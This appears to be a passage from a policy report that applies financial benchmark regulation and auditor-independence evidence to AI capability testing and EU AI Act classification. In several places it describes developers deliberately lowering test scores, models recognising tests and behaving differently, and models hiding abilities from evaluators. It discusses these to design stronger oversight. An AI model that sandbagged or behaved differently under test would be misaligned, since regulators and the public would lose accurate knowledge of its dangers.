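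IOSCO's 19 principles make the administrator responsible for the whole process, even if other companies collect the data or do the calculation. They also cover conflicts of interest, data quality, published methods, complaints and audits. They are only recommendations, and most of IOSCO's members did not regulate administrators at the time. IOSCO asked administrators to publish each year how far they complied and to explain any departures.

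IOSCO's principles require an active market with real transactions between independent parties behind every benchmark, but on a given day the administrator may rely mostly on offers or expert judgement. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had strongly advocated basing benchmarks on actual transactions. In FindKnowDo's *IOSCO's Final Report on Principles for Financial Benchmarks (with Lofchie Comment)*, a lawyer calls IOSCO's wording a graceful rejection of that position. The compromise suits markets with few trades, but it preserves some of the discretion that LIBOR submitters abused.

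### How the EU made the principles binding

*Regulation (EU) 2016/1011*, usually called the Benchmarks Regulation, made similar principles law from 1 January 2018. National regulators supervise most EU benchmark administrators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the administrators of the most important benchmarks and many administrators from outside the EU.

**Authorisation.** An administrator must apply to its regulator for authorisation, and the regulator has four months to decide on a complete application. ESMA keeps a public register of administrators, and banks, insurers and funds may not start using a critical benchmark if its administrator isn't listed. An administrator without approval therefore loses customers even if the regulator has no authority over it. For most breaches, regulators must be able to fine a company at least €1 million or 10 percent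 of its yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

**Conflicts of interest.** The administrator must separate its benchmark work from any business that could create a conflict, and must not pay staff in a way that gives them a stake in the result. If it can't manage a conflict, the regulator can order it to end the relationship that causes it or stop producing the benchmark. The British Bankers' Association would have struggled to meet this standard because it represented the banks it was supposed to oversee.

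**Oversight.** A permanent oversight function reviews the method at least once a year, follows up on audits and reports suspicious data to the regulator. For interest-rate benchmarks, this must be an independent committee that meets at least every four months and publishes its members' conflicts of interest.

**Input data.** For interest rates, contributors should generally use data in this order:

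1. their own transactions in the market that the benchmark measures or, if there are too few, in related markets
2. other parties' transactions that they have observed
3. committed quotes, which are offers that the party making them must honour
4. indicative quotes or expert judgement

So a submitter with enough real loans to report would normally have no reason to follow a broker's prediction. If the data no longer represents the market, the administrator must change the data, the contributors or the method, or stop producing the benchmark.

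The administrator must publish the key elements of its method. Before any major change, it must give notice, invite comments, and publish the comments and its replies, except where a commenter asks for confidentiality.

A benchmark's administrator must write a code of conduct for contributors that specifies who may submit data and how they may use discretion. Interest rate submitters must work in a separate place from derivatives traders, and their employer must record their communications with traders and brokers about submissions. Matthew Connolly's requests at Deutsche Bank would have broken rules like these even though the bank could have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

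**Records and complaints.** The administrator must keep records for five years, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the figure. People who had no part in producing a figure must investigate complaints about it and reply to them, but the Regulation doesn't give the complainant a right to a new figure.

A benchmark's administrator must publish a plan for changing or ending it. Banks and funds that use the benchmark must have their own plans, which name an alternative where feasible. For some important benchmarks, the Commission can designate a replacement that takes over in contracts with no suitable fallback.

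### Which benchmarks face the strictest rules

The Regulation puts the heaviest duties on "critical" benchmarks. A benchmark can qualify if contracts, financial instruments and funds worth at least €500 billion depend on it. The threshold falls to €400 billion if the benchmark has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. A benchmark that is critical to a single member state can also qualify. A benchmark is "significant" if an average of at least €50 billion depends on it over six months, or if a regulator has designated it. Benchmarks calculated by formula from stock exchange data and similar regulated sources are exempt from most of the rules on contributors, because nobody submits an estimate.

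Respondents to IOSCO's consultation warned that heavy duties would drive contributors away and make benchmarks less representative. The Regulation addresses this risk by letting regulators compel contributions to critical benchmarks that depend mainly on supervised companies such as banks.

If a bank wants to leave the panel for such a benchmark, the administrator has 14 days to assess the effect, and the regulator can keep the bank on the panel for up to four weeks while it makes its own assessment. If the departure threatens the benchmark, the regulator can require banks to contribute for up to a year at a time and five years in total. It can choose banks that have never contributed, based on their size in the market. It can't make banks trade, so this power can preserve a panel but not the market that the panel is supposed to measure.

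### Why the EU narrowed the rules

Until the end of 2025, all benchmark administrators in the EU needed authorisation or registration, according to the law firm CMS. *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) removed most smaller benchmarks from the main rules on 1 January 2026. Those rules now cover critical and significant benchmarks, two types of climate benchmark, and some commodity benchmarks. The preamble cites a "disproportionate regulatory burden" on administrators of smaller benchmarks as the reason, but doesn't quantify it.

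Critics could also cite the narrower rules elsewhere. Clifford Chance's *EU Cuts Scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025) notes that other jurisdictions regulated only their systemically important benchmarks, and that many didn't regulate administrators at all. Administrators outside the EU faced a significant burden when they sought permission for EU companies to use their benchmarks.

The original law arguably covered too many benchmarks, but that doesn't mean its safeguards were wrong. The amendment kept most of them for the benchmarks that matter most. It also lets administrators volunteer for supervision once €20 billion depends on their benchmark, presumably because some customers value supervision. A reliable benchmark can also help people who have no part in setting it. Duffie, Dworczak and Zhu show in *Benchmarks in Search Markets* that, under some conditions, a benchmark increases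 beneficial trade and makes it cheaper for customers to find a good price. This is a reason to protect widely used benchmarks, but a weak reason to put the same duties on an index that few people use.

The narrowed law resembles the AI Act. An administrator must notify its regulator when use of a benchmark reaches €50 billion, just as a developer must report that it expects to pass 10²⁵ operations in training a model. Regulators can also designate benchmarks below the threshold. But training compute is a less direct guide to harm, because it measures the resources used to build a model, while the €50 billion threshold measures how much depends on a benchmark and so roughly how much harm its failure could do.

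Legislators writing AI rules could avoid the EU's original mistake by regulating only the tests that can trigger a legal duty. University researchers who publish a benchmark shouldn't need a licence just because a regulator might use it. The Benchmarks Regulation similarly protects index providers that don't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that anyone is using their index as a financial benchmark.

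### Did reform make financial benchmarks better?

In 2014, IOSCO reviewed three administrators of interest rate benchmarks and found that they needed to do more to follow its principles, particularly on basing their rates on enough real data. It recommended another review in mid-2015, according to its announcement on the financial news site Mondo Visione. The 2014 review took place before the EU law existed, and it measured compliance with the principles but did not test whether manipulation had fallen.

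LIBOR's replacement suggests that better governance can't keep a rate in use with too few real loans behind it, though EURIBOR survived. Even if manipulation has fallen since 2012, it would be hard to tell how much the EU's rules contributed, because large fines and the move to transaction-based rates gave traders less reason and less opportunity to cheat.

### How to weight data that people want to distort

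The Regulation ranks types of data but leaves the formula to the administrator. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) studies how to choose that formula when the people who supply the data profit from the result. The administrator wants to estimate a fair market value from a set of trades. Some traders would gain if the benchmark moved, and only they know how much. *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explains that they have to trade at a distorted price to move it. This costs them money, so the administrator looks for weights for the trades that make manipulation expensive but still give an accurate estimate.

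Suppose three banks each borrow €100 million for a year at 2.50 percent. A trader who wants a higher benchmark then borrows €1 million at 3.00 percent, which costs an extra €5,000 in interest. If every loan counts equally, the benchmark rises to 2.625 percent. If loans count in proportion to their size, it rises only to about 2.502 percent. To raise the size-weighted benchmark to 2.625 percent, the trader would have to borrow €100 million at 3.00 percent, which would cost an extra €500,000.

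A small trade should get little weight because it is cheap to distort. But if weight kept growing with size, one very large trader could dominate the result. If the administrator can prevent traders from splitting their trades, the best formula in the model gives nearly equal weight to all large trades.

If it can't, a trader could gain influence by dividing one large trade into several smaller ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) showed that the best linear unbiased formula is then the volume-weighted average price, in which each trade counts in proportion to its size. Splitting a €100 million loan into a hundred loans of €1 million doesn't change this average, but with equal weights the split would push the benchmark in the example to about 2.985 percent.

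Other models give different answers. Jarrow and Li (2022) find that volume weighting encourages manipulation by a large trader who trades both an asset and derivatives linked to it, while equal weighting discourages it. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, shows that the best formula depends on how the cost of manipulation arises:

- If each price becomes increasingly expensive to distort as the distortion grows, the cheapest attack is to move every price slightly. The mean resists this best.
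- If distorting a price costs the same however far it moves, the cheapest attack on a mean is to move a few prices a long way. The median resists this best.
- If both kinds of cost matter, the best formula is usually a trimmed mean, like LIBOR's.

Hernando-Veciana also finds that prices that are cheaper to distort should get less weight.

Applying this to AI capability scores is an inference. A developer that makes its model underperform on a test probably needs little more effort to lower the score by 50 points than by five, though the larger drop is more likely to arouse suspicion. This favours using the median score rather than the mean. Suppose a model scores 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 on five tests, and the legal threshold is 70. If the developer cuts the 78 to 20, the mean falls from 74 to 62.4, which is below the threshold. The median falls only to 72, and the developer would have to lower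 three of the five scores to get it below 70.

A median suits loan prices better than AI tests, because five prices for the same loan are estimates of one thing, whereas five AI tests may measure different abilities. A median would hide an exceptional score on a hacking test, which may be the result that matters most. The advice to give less weight to data that companies can distort with little to lose is also a poor fit for AI. A developer that fakes a low programming score risks embarrassment, because it advertises that skill to customers, but faking a low score on a bioweapons test would lose it almost no sales. The tests that developers lose least by distorting are therefore often the ones regulators need most, so a regulator should protect those tests better instead of giving them less weight.

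### Who would fill each role in AI?

The Benchmarks Regulation covers only figures used for financial contracts, financial instruments and investment funds. Its rules have no legal force for AI tests and can serve only as an analogy.

If the EU adopted a capability trigger and the AI Office ran the tests, the AI Office would be the administrator. Under California's law, each developer would be the administrator of the tests on its own models.

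The Regulation exempts central banks, as well as public authorities that produce benchmarks for public policy purposes. The IOSCO Principles have a similar exemption for national authorities. An AI law that copied this exemption would impose no duties on the AI Office as an administrator, even though the Office's errors could put a company in the wrong legal tier.

A contributor is someone who supplies data that the administrator couldn't readily get elsewhere. A developer that reports its training compute fits this definition well. Unlike LIBOR's banks, it also does the calculation itself. In a capability test, the developer is a contributor if it gives the administrator private access to a model before release. If the administrator instead buys ordinary access after release, it doesn't need a contributor, and the developer has less opportunity to submit a special version.

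"Transaction data" means prices or other values from deals between unaffiliated parties in a competitive market. For training compute, the closest equivalent is a bill from an independent cloud company, since the developer has no reason to pay for chips it didn't use. A record from a cloud company in the same corporate group as the developer is weaker evidence. An order of preference for compute could put independent cloud records first, then automatic logs from the developer's own chips, then a calculation from the model's size and training data, and last a staff estimate.

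Capability tests have no real equivalent. The best available evidence is a complete record of a test the administrator ran itself. The next best is a record from an independent evaluator, then one from the developer, and last the developer's summary.

### Testing the rules one by one

| Rule for financial benchmarks | Possible rule for AI | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | A result has legal effect only if an approved administrator produced it | Good |
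| Conflicts of interest | A developer can't own or directly fund a test that classifies its models | Good, but someone else must pay |
| Oversight | An independent committee reviews the tests | Good, but once a year is too slow |
| Order of input data | Independent records come before estimates | Good for compute, weak for capability |
| Published method and consultation | The administrator publishes the scoring rule, settings and threshold, but not the questions | Partial |
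| Contributors' code | Staff who count compute or prepare a model for testing work apart from the launch team and record any request to change a result | Good |
| Records | The developer keeps the exact model tested, and the administrator keeps the software and answers | Very good, because someone can repeat the test |
| Complaints | People who had no part in the test review a disputed score | Good, but they need power to correct it |
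| Compelled contribution | A developer must provide a model for testing | Good, because a developer near the threshold gains by refusing |
| Cessation | The law provides for a new test before the old one wears out | Good, and more urgent than in finance |

The rules on people and records transfer best to AI. They don't depend on what the benchmark measures, so an AI regulator could adopt most of them without waiting for better tests. The code of conduct for contributors would be especially useful for training compute, because it could forbid managers from asking staff to use whichever counting method gives the lower figure.

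### Where the analogy fails

A regulator can check a financial benchmark against real transaction prices, which the benchmark's administrator doesn't control. A borrower who pays 3.00 percent instead of 2.50 loses money, and the lender has the opposite interest. People can manipulate markets, but doing so usually costs someone money. A model's ability to help make a pathogen has no market price, so a regulator can't check a test score against one. It would need other evidence, such as controlled experiments in which people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. Such experiments are slower and answer a narrower question.

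Another difference is that an AI model can respond to the test. A loan doesn't change when an administrator includes it in an average, although traders may change their behaviour. An AI developer can train the model on similar tasks, and the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Separating submitters from traders reduces the influence of people with a stake in the result, but organisational rules like this can't prevent a model from recognising a test.

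The publication requirement conflicts more directly with AI testing. A bank that knows the formula for an interest rate still has to make or report loans to influence the rate, whereas a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to answer them correctly or incorrectly. Even consulting on a new test carries a risk, because it gives developers time to prepare. The Regulation requires publication of only the "key elements" of a method, so the questions could stay secret, but developers would then find it harder to show that a question is faulty.

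AI tests also have no equivalent of LIBOR's panel of banks, which limited the effect of any one bank's false submission. Repeated tests by independent evaluators could reduce random errors, but if the developer gives them all the same weakened model, they will all get the wrong result.

AI tests become outdated much faster than interest-rate benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, less time than the EU might take to agree an amendment. The EU's power to replace a financial benchmark offers a partial solution. When the Commission replaces a rate, it must include an adjustment for the difference between the old rate and the new one. An AI regulator could similarly give the old and new tests to the same reference model. If the model scored 70 on the old test and 40 on the new one, a threshold of 70 would become 40.

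That conversion would be much less reliable than one between two interest rates, which can use years of daily figures. Only a few models might have scores on both AI tests, and they might rank differently on each. A model just below the old threshold could then be above the new one without having changed.

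## Who should run the tests, and who checks the testers?

Even a well-designed test with a sensible threshold depends on who runs it. A developer can test its own model, hire an outside evaluator, accept one assigned by a public authority, or have the authority test the model itself. Outside testers are more independent, but they are open to capture, meaning they may come to serve the company they are supposed to check.

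| Who runs the test | Expertise | Access to the model | Cost to the public | Independence | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Very high | Complete | Very low | None | The tester works for the company |
| An evaluator the developer hires | Often high | Whatever the contract allows | Low | Weak | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| An evaluator an authority assigns | High, if enough good evaluators exist | Whatever the law lets the authority demand | Moderate, unless developers pay a levy | Fairly strong | The evaluator hopes to work for a developer later |
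| The authority | Depends on whom it can recruit | Whatever the law lets it demand | High | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Political pressure, or staff who want jobs at developers |

### Developers that test themselves

A developer's staff can test a model before training ends, and they know which instructions and software bring out its full ability. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares ways of creating new tests, a slightly different task from running them. They find that developers can create tests well and cheaply when the work needs rare skills and deep access to the model. If a danger is close and no good test exists, they would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest.

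They also warn that a developer's conflict of interest is especially serious when its test results inform regulation. A low score on a developer's own hacking test is weak evidence that a law shouldn't apply to it. A high score is more convincing, because the developer has little reason to exaggerate it except in advertising. A regulator could therefore accept results that count against the developer and concentrate on checking those that favor it.

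### Evaluators that the developer hires

Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But a hired evaluator often depends on the developer for access and income. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the need for repeat business could lead the evaluator to produce favourable assessments.

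Credit ratings show how this can happen. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid and can choose the agency. Ratings also became legal triggers. From 1975, for example, US rules used them to help set how much capital a brokerage firm had to hold against its bonds.

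Moody's began charging borrowers for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers, but the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. After the change, S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds for which its conflict of interest was greater, for instance because it expected larger fees.

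The agencies' most expensive failure involved bonds backed by mortgages. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor statistical models and falling house prices explain part of this, so the conflict of interest doesn't account for all the downgrades.

More competition among evaluators may not help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to help create a market for AI evaluations. That would increase the supply of expertise, but if developers choose the evaluator, it would also give them more chances to pick one that suits them.

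In 2010 the US Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. It also ordered a study of a system in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to certain complex bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission completed the study in 2012 but never introduced the system.

The yearly audits that Illinois will require of large developers from 2028 could have the same weakness. If the developer pays for the audit, the law's ban on financial interests can hardly prohibit the fee, so the auditor could still depend on the developer to hire it again.

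An audit duty can also fail because companies decide for themselves whether it applies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the others had broken the law and which had decided it didn't cover them.

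### Scoring the evaluators

The EU's AI Office wants to score the outside evaluators that developers of systemic-risk models hire under the EU's code of practice. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the scores would cover qualifications and independence. An evaluator should know the field it is testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to run the evaluation. It should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

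The experts were broadly positive but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, which are difficult to score. For example, an evaluator that earns 5 percent of its income from each of ten developers may look independent of each one, yet it depends on the industry for half its income.

The AI Office chose participants for their record in running evaluations or their work on AI governance. They know the subject best, but some may later be scored under the criteria they helped to shape. Those participants could favour requirements that are easier for established organisations to meet than for newcomers.

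Scoring evaluators only partly ensures that their tests are good, because an organisation with an excellent record may still have no reliable way to measure a new danger. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that no standards then existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. They wanted results that hold outside the test and that other people can reproduce.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

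The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It plans an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks what evaluators should see, including models the developer uses only internally, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

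Giving evaluators access to a model throughout its development would make some kinds of cheating much harder. They could notice if its hacking ability suddenly fell just before the official test and ask the engineers why. Evaluators who receive only the finished model have no earlier version to compare it with.

But evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their view of the risks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that bank supervisors, including examiners who worked on site, had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

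The AI Office asks whether to rotate individual evaluators and require a cooling-off period. It also asks how evaluators could publish their findings, on what grounds a developer could delay or redact a report, and whether the published version should say if the missing material affects the conclusions. Without such a statement, a developer could remove the one finding that changes the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

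The best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The auditors needed certification, and the rules limited how many plants each could audit.

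Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the auditors' readings again.
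- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, where most of the auditing was unreliable. The auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

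Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, which suggests that the old system's incentives caused much of the false reporting.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had a strong reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. An honest AI evaluation might have less effect if the only consequence is a published summary.

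The Gujarat plants wanted readings below a legal limit, just as a developer near a capability threshold would want a low score. Certification alone didn't keep the auditors honest, which is a reason to doubt that scoring AI evaluators would be enough. But the experiment introduced most of its changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat measurements.

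AI also has far fewer companies and qualified testers than Gujarat had plants and auditors. If only three organisations can run a particular bioweapons test, random assignment still leaves each with a one-in-three chance of getting the job, and all three may want other work from the same developer. Finding out what a model can do is also harder than measuring soot in a chimney. An evaluator could follow every instruction and still miss an ability by not looking hard enough.

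Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for factory emissions, because a stored model stays the same. If the regulator repeated a random fifth of all tests, there would be about a 67 percent chance of it repeating at least one of five falsified results. The regulator would still have to allow for normal differences between runs.

Random selection is less useful for deciding which companies to test. In a companion experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own targeted inspections, which the researchers estimated reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. An AI regulator might do best to use its own judgment to choose which models to test,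 while assigning evaluators at random.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU already has much of the legal authority needed for assigned evaluators. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can assess whether a developer is meeting its obligations if the information the Office has requested isn't enough. It can also investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

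Article 92 doesn't expressly allow the AI Office to test a model in order to classify it. Suppose a model was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and its developer has never treated it as a systemic-risk model. The AI Office could make the plausible but untested argument that testing the model counts as checking compliance, because the developer had a duty to notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, and only a test can show whether it does.

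*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the access rules. Under Article 2(1), a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, because slow access can stop a test as effectively as a refusal. For example, an evaluation that needs 100,000 answers will take 100 days if the developer allows 1,000 a day.

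Article 2(2) lets the Commission ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. This can include:

- ordinary access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses
- access to models inside the company
- source code
- the model's weights, which are the parameters it learned in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it

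These kinds of access help evaluators detect different forms of cheating. With the weights, they could train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, or look for abilities that the model hides in tests. With access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check whether customers get the version that was tested. The developer must also remove any technical limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

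The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, so a developer could reasonably object to handing over weights for a simple question-and-answer test. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing. Before asking for access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Developers'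 answers may determine whether the AI Office needs to test a model, since Article 92 lets it test for compliance only if the information it has is insufficient.

### Whom the Commission can appoint

Under Article 4, the Commission can publish a call with selection criteria, keep a standing list of suitable applicants, and appoint experts from that list without a further selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or select experts under the EU's procurement rules. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission.

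Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also look at the expert's contracts with the developer concerned or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information.

The 12-month rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone. If an evaluator's contract with the developer ended eight months ago, the Commission must take it into account but can still appoint them. If it ended 14 months ago, the Commission can choose whether to consider it. The rule covers only past contracts, so it misses the conflict of interest of an expert who hopes to work for the developer next year. Article 3 doesn't set a cooling-off period after the appointment, although Article 8 requires outside advisers who see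 confidential files on a developer's behalf to report certain new jobs for three years.

A developer can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the person doesn't meet the Act's criteria. These include expertise and independence from AI developers. The objection doesn't pause the evaluation automatically. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, but Article 3 doesn't say that it must. (The provision also refers to the wrong paragraph when it mentions these observations, which a careful lawyer might try to exploit.)

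A high bar for disqualifying experts stops a developer from delaying a test by objecting to one expert after another. But it gives little protection against less obvious bias, such as that of an expert who has publicly called for a ban on the developer's products. A more balanced rule might let each side reject one name from a shortlist without giving reasons.

The Commission could adopt part of the Gujarat system without changing the law. Nothing in Article 4 appears to prevent it from drawing names from its standing list by lot, within each specialism. It could also ask a second expert to repeat some of the tests. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider an expert's earlier appointments when judging independence, presumably because someone who relies on the Commission for work may want to please it.

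### Public testing institutes

A public authority that runs its own tests doesn't depend on developers for future contracts, and it can use classified information that private evaluators may not be allowed to see. Thurnherr and colleagues cite Stein and colleagues' review of nine auditing systems, which found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues also warned that too much public involvement might make the system less efficient.

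The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build this expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before release. The institute has also recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Because it needs a developer's permission to test future models, it has a reason to be tactful about the flaws it finds in the current one.

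The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published in November 2026, similarly objects that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in UK policy, including the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

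In October, the UK government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the UK might struggle to enforce this power against a company with no staff or sales in the country.

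The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 from the former AI Safety Institute and described it as "pro-innovation, pro-science". It now seems to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

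The center can't compel a developer to submit a model either, because the federal framework for testing hacking ability is voluntary. Even if every company took part, a test of hacking wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The center's independence from politicians is also in doubt. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a test result. But if companies eventually need good enough scores to release their models, a White House that wants to help or punish a company would have a reason to interfere. Outsiders would struggle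 to detect interference without published methods or results.

A legal power to demand access would solve only part of the problem in either country. The institute would also need a secure budget and a leader whom ministers or the president couldn't easily dismiss over an unwelcome result. It would need outsiders to repeat some of its tests, since a public body can make mistakes even without pressure.

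### Public law and technical standards as models

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that AI policy should draw on the laws that require US government agencies to measure whether their programmes and purchases work. These laws make evaluation a continuing duty, with trials and monitoring under real conditions, while AI companies often rely on one-off tests and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the main institutional problems.

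A legal right to test matters because licence terms can prohibit testing. One AI company offered a law school a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of its system, and removed the restriction only after last-minute negotiations. A regulator could run into a similar clause if it secretly bought ordinary access to a model to test it, much as cars are tested on the road. A law could make such clauses unenforceable against official evaluators.

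Current US guidance on government use of AI requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment and to have an independent internal reviewer. That reviewer can catch mistakes but still works for the organisation that wants to use the system. The guidance also focuses on whether a system works well for a particular agency. Classifying a frontier model requires estimating what strangers might do with it, which a trial in one government office can't reveal. Public law is therefore more useful for deciding who should have a duty to test, and with what budget, than for deciding what the tests should contain.

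Technical standards are another possible model. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards. A standard in the usual sense is a way of doing something technical that experts develop by consensus, typically with approval from a recognised body. AI evaluations often come from a single company or research group, with little consultation or concern about conflicts of interest. Abdu and Jacobs argue that calling these evaluations standards gives them an authority they haven't earned.

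Choosing what to test is also partly a political decision. Someone has to decide whether a model's ability to help with cyberattacks matters more than its ability to manipulate voters, and how much risk is acceptable. If AI engineers make these decisions while designing a benchmark, the public may never notice. Abdu and Jacobs also want subject specialists to have more influence, because skill in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on privacy or civil rights.

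Making evaluations more like standards probably wouldn't prevent companies from capturing the process. Companies can capture standards bodies too, by paying for the research behind a standard or filling the committee that writes it. A large company may even favour complicated standards because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

Consensus is also slow, and open discussion of a test would help developers prepare for it. An authority could consult widely on which dangers matter, how much risk is acceptable and who may serve as an evaluator, since these decisions can last for years. A small group of specialists could then write the test questions in private and replace them as often as necessary.

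## How can a developer contest a classification in the EU?

A developer that thinks its model is in the wrong tier can argue its case to the Commission first, under Article 52 of the AI Act, and then go to the EU's courts. Much of Article 52's wording comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms, called "gatekeepers". No AI developer is known to have challenged a classification in court, so the platforms' lawsuits are the best guide to how judges would treat such a case.

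### Article 52 step by step

The procedure starts when a developer notifies the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must do this within two weeks once its model has high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that it will. Under the narrower interpretation in the Commission's guidelines, only compute triggers this duty until a delegated act adds benchmarks. On that reading, a developer need not notify the Commission about a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, even if it scores very well, though a court might read Article 52 differently.

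The developer can attach arguments against the classification to its notice. These arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. The developer bears the burden of proof.

A developer would usually argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, so the presumption based on compute is wrong. It can also concede that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, however. If a model is capable of explaining how to make a pathogen and refuses to, the refusals help the developer meet its legal duties but don't remove them. The guidelines give no example of a version of this second argument that would succeed.

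Under the guidelines, developers should submit actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. They are also strongly advised to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. Officials will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations has a better chance than one whose model used 5 × 10²⁵ and got the same scores.

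The two-week notification period can begin before training does, so a developer may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. If the finished model is weaker than forecast, Article 52 gives the developer no express right to a second decision.

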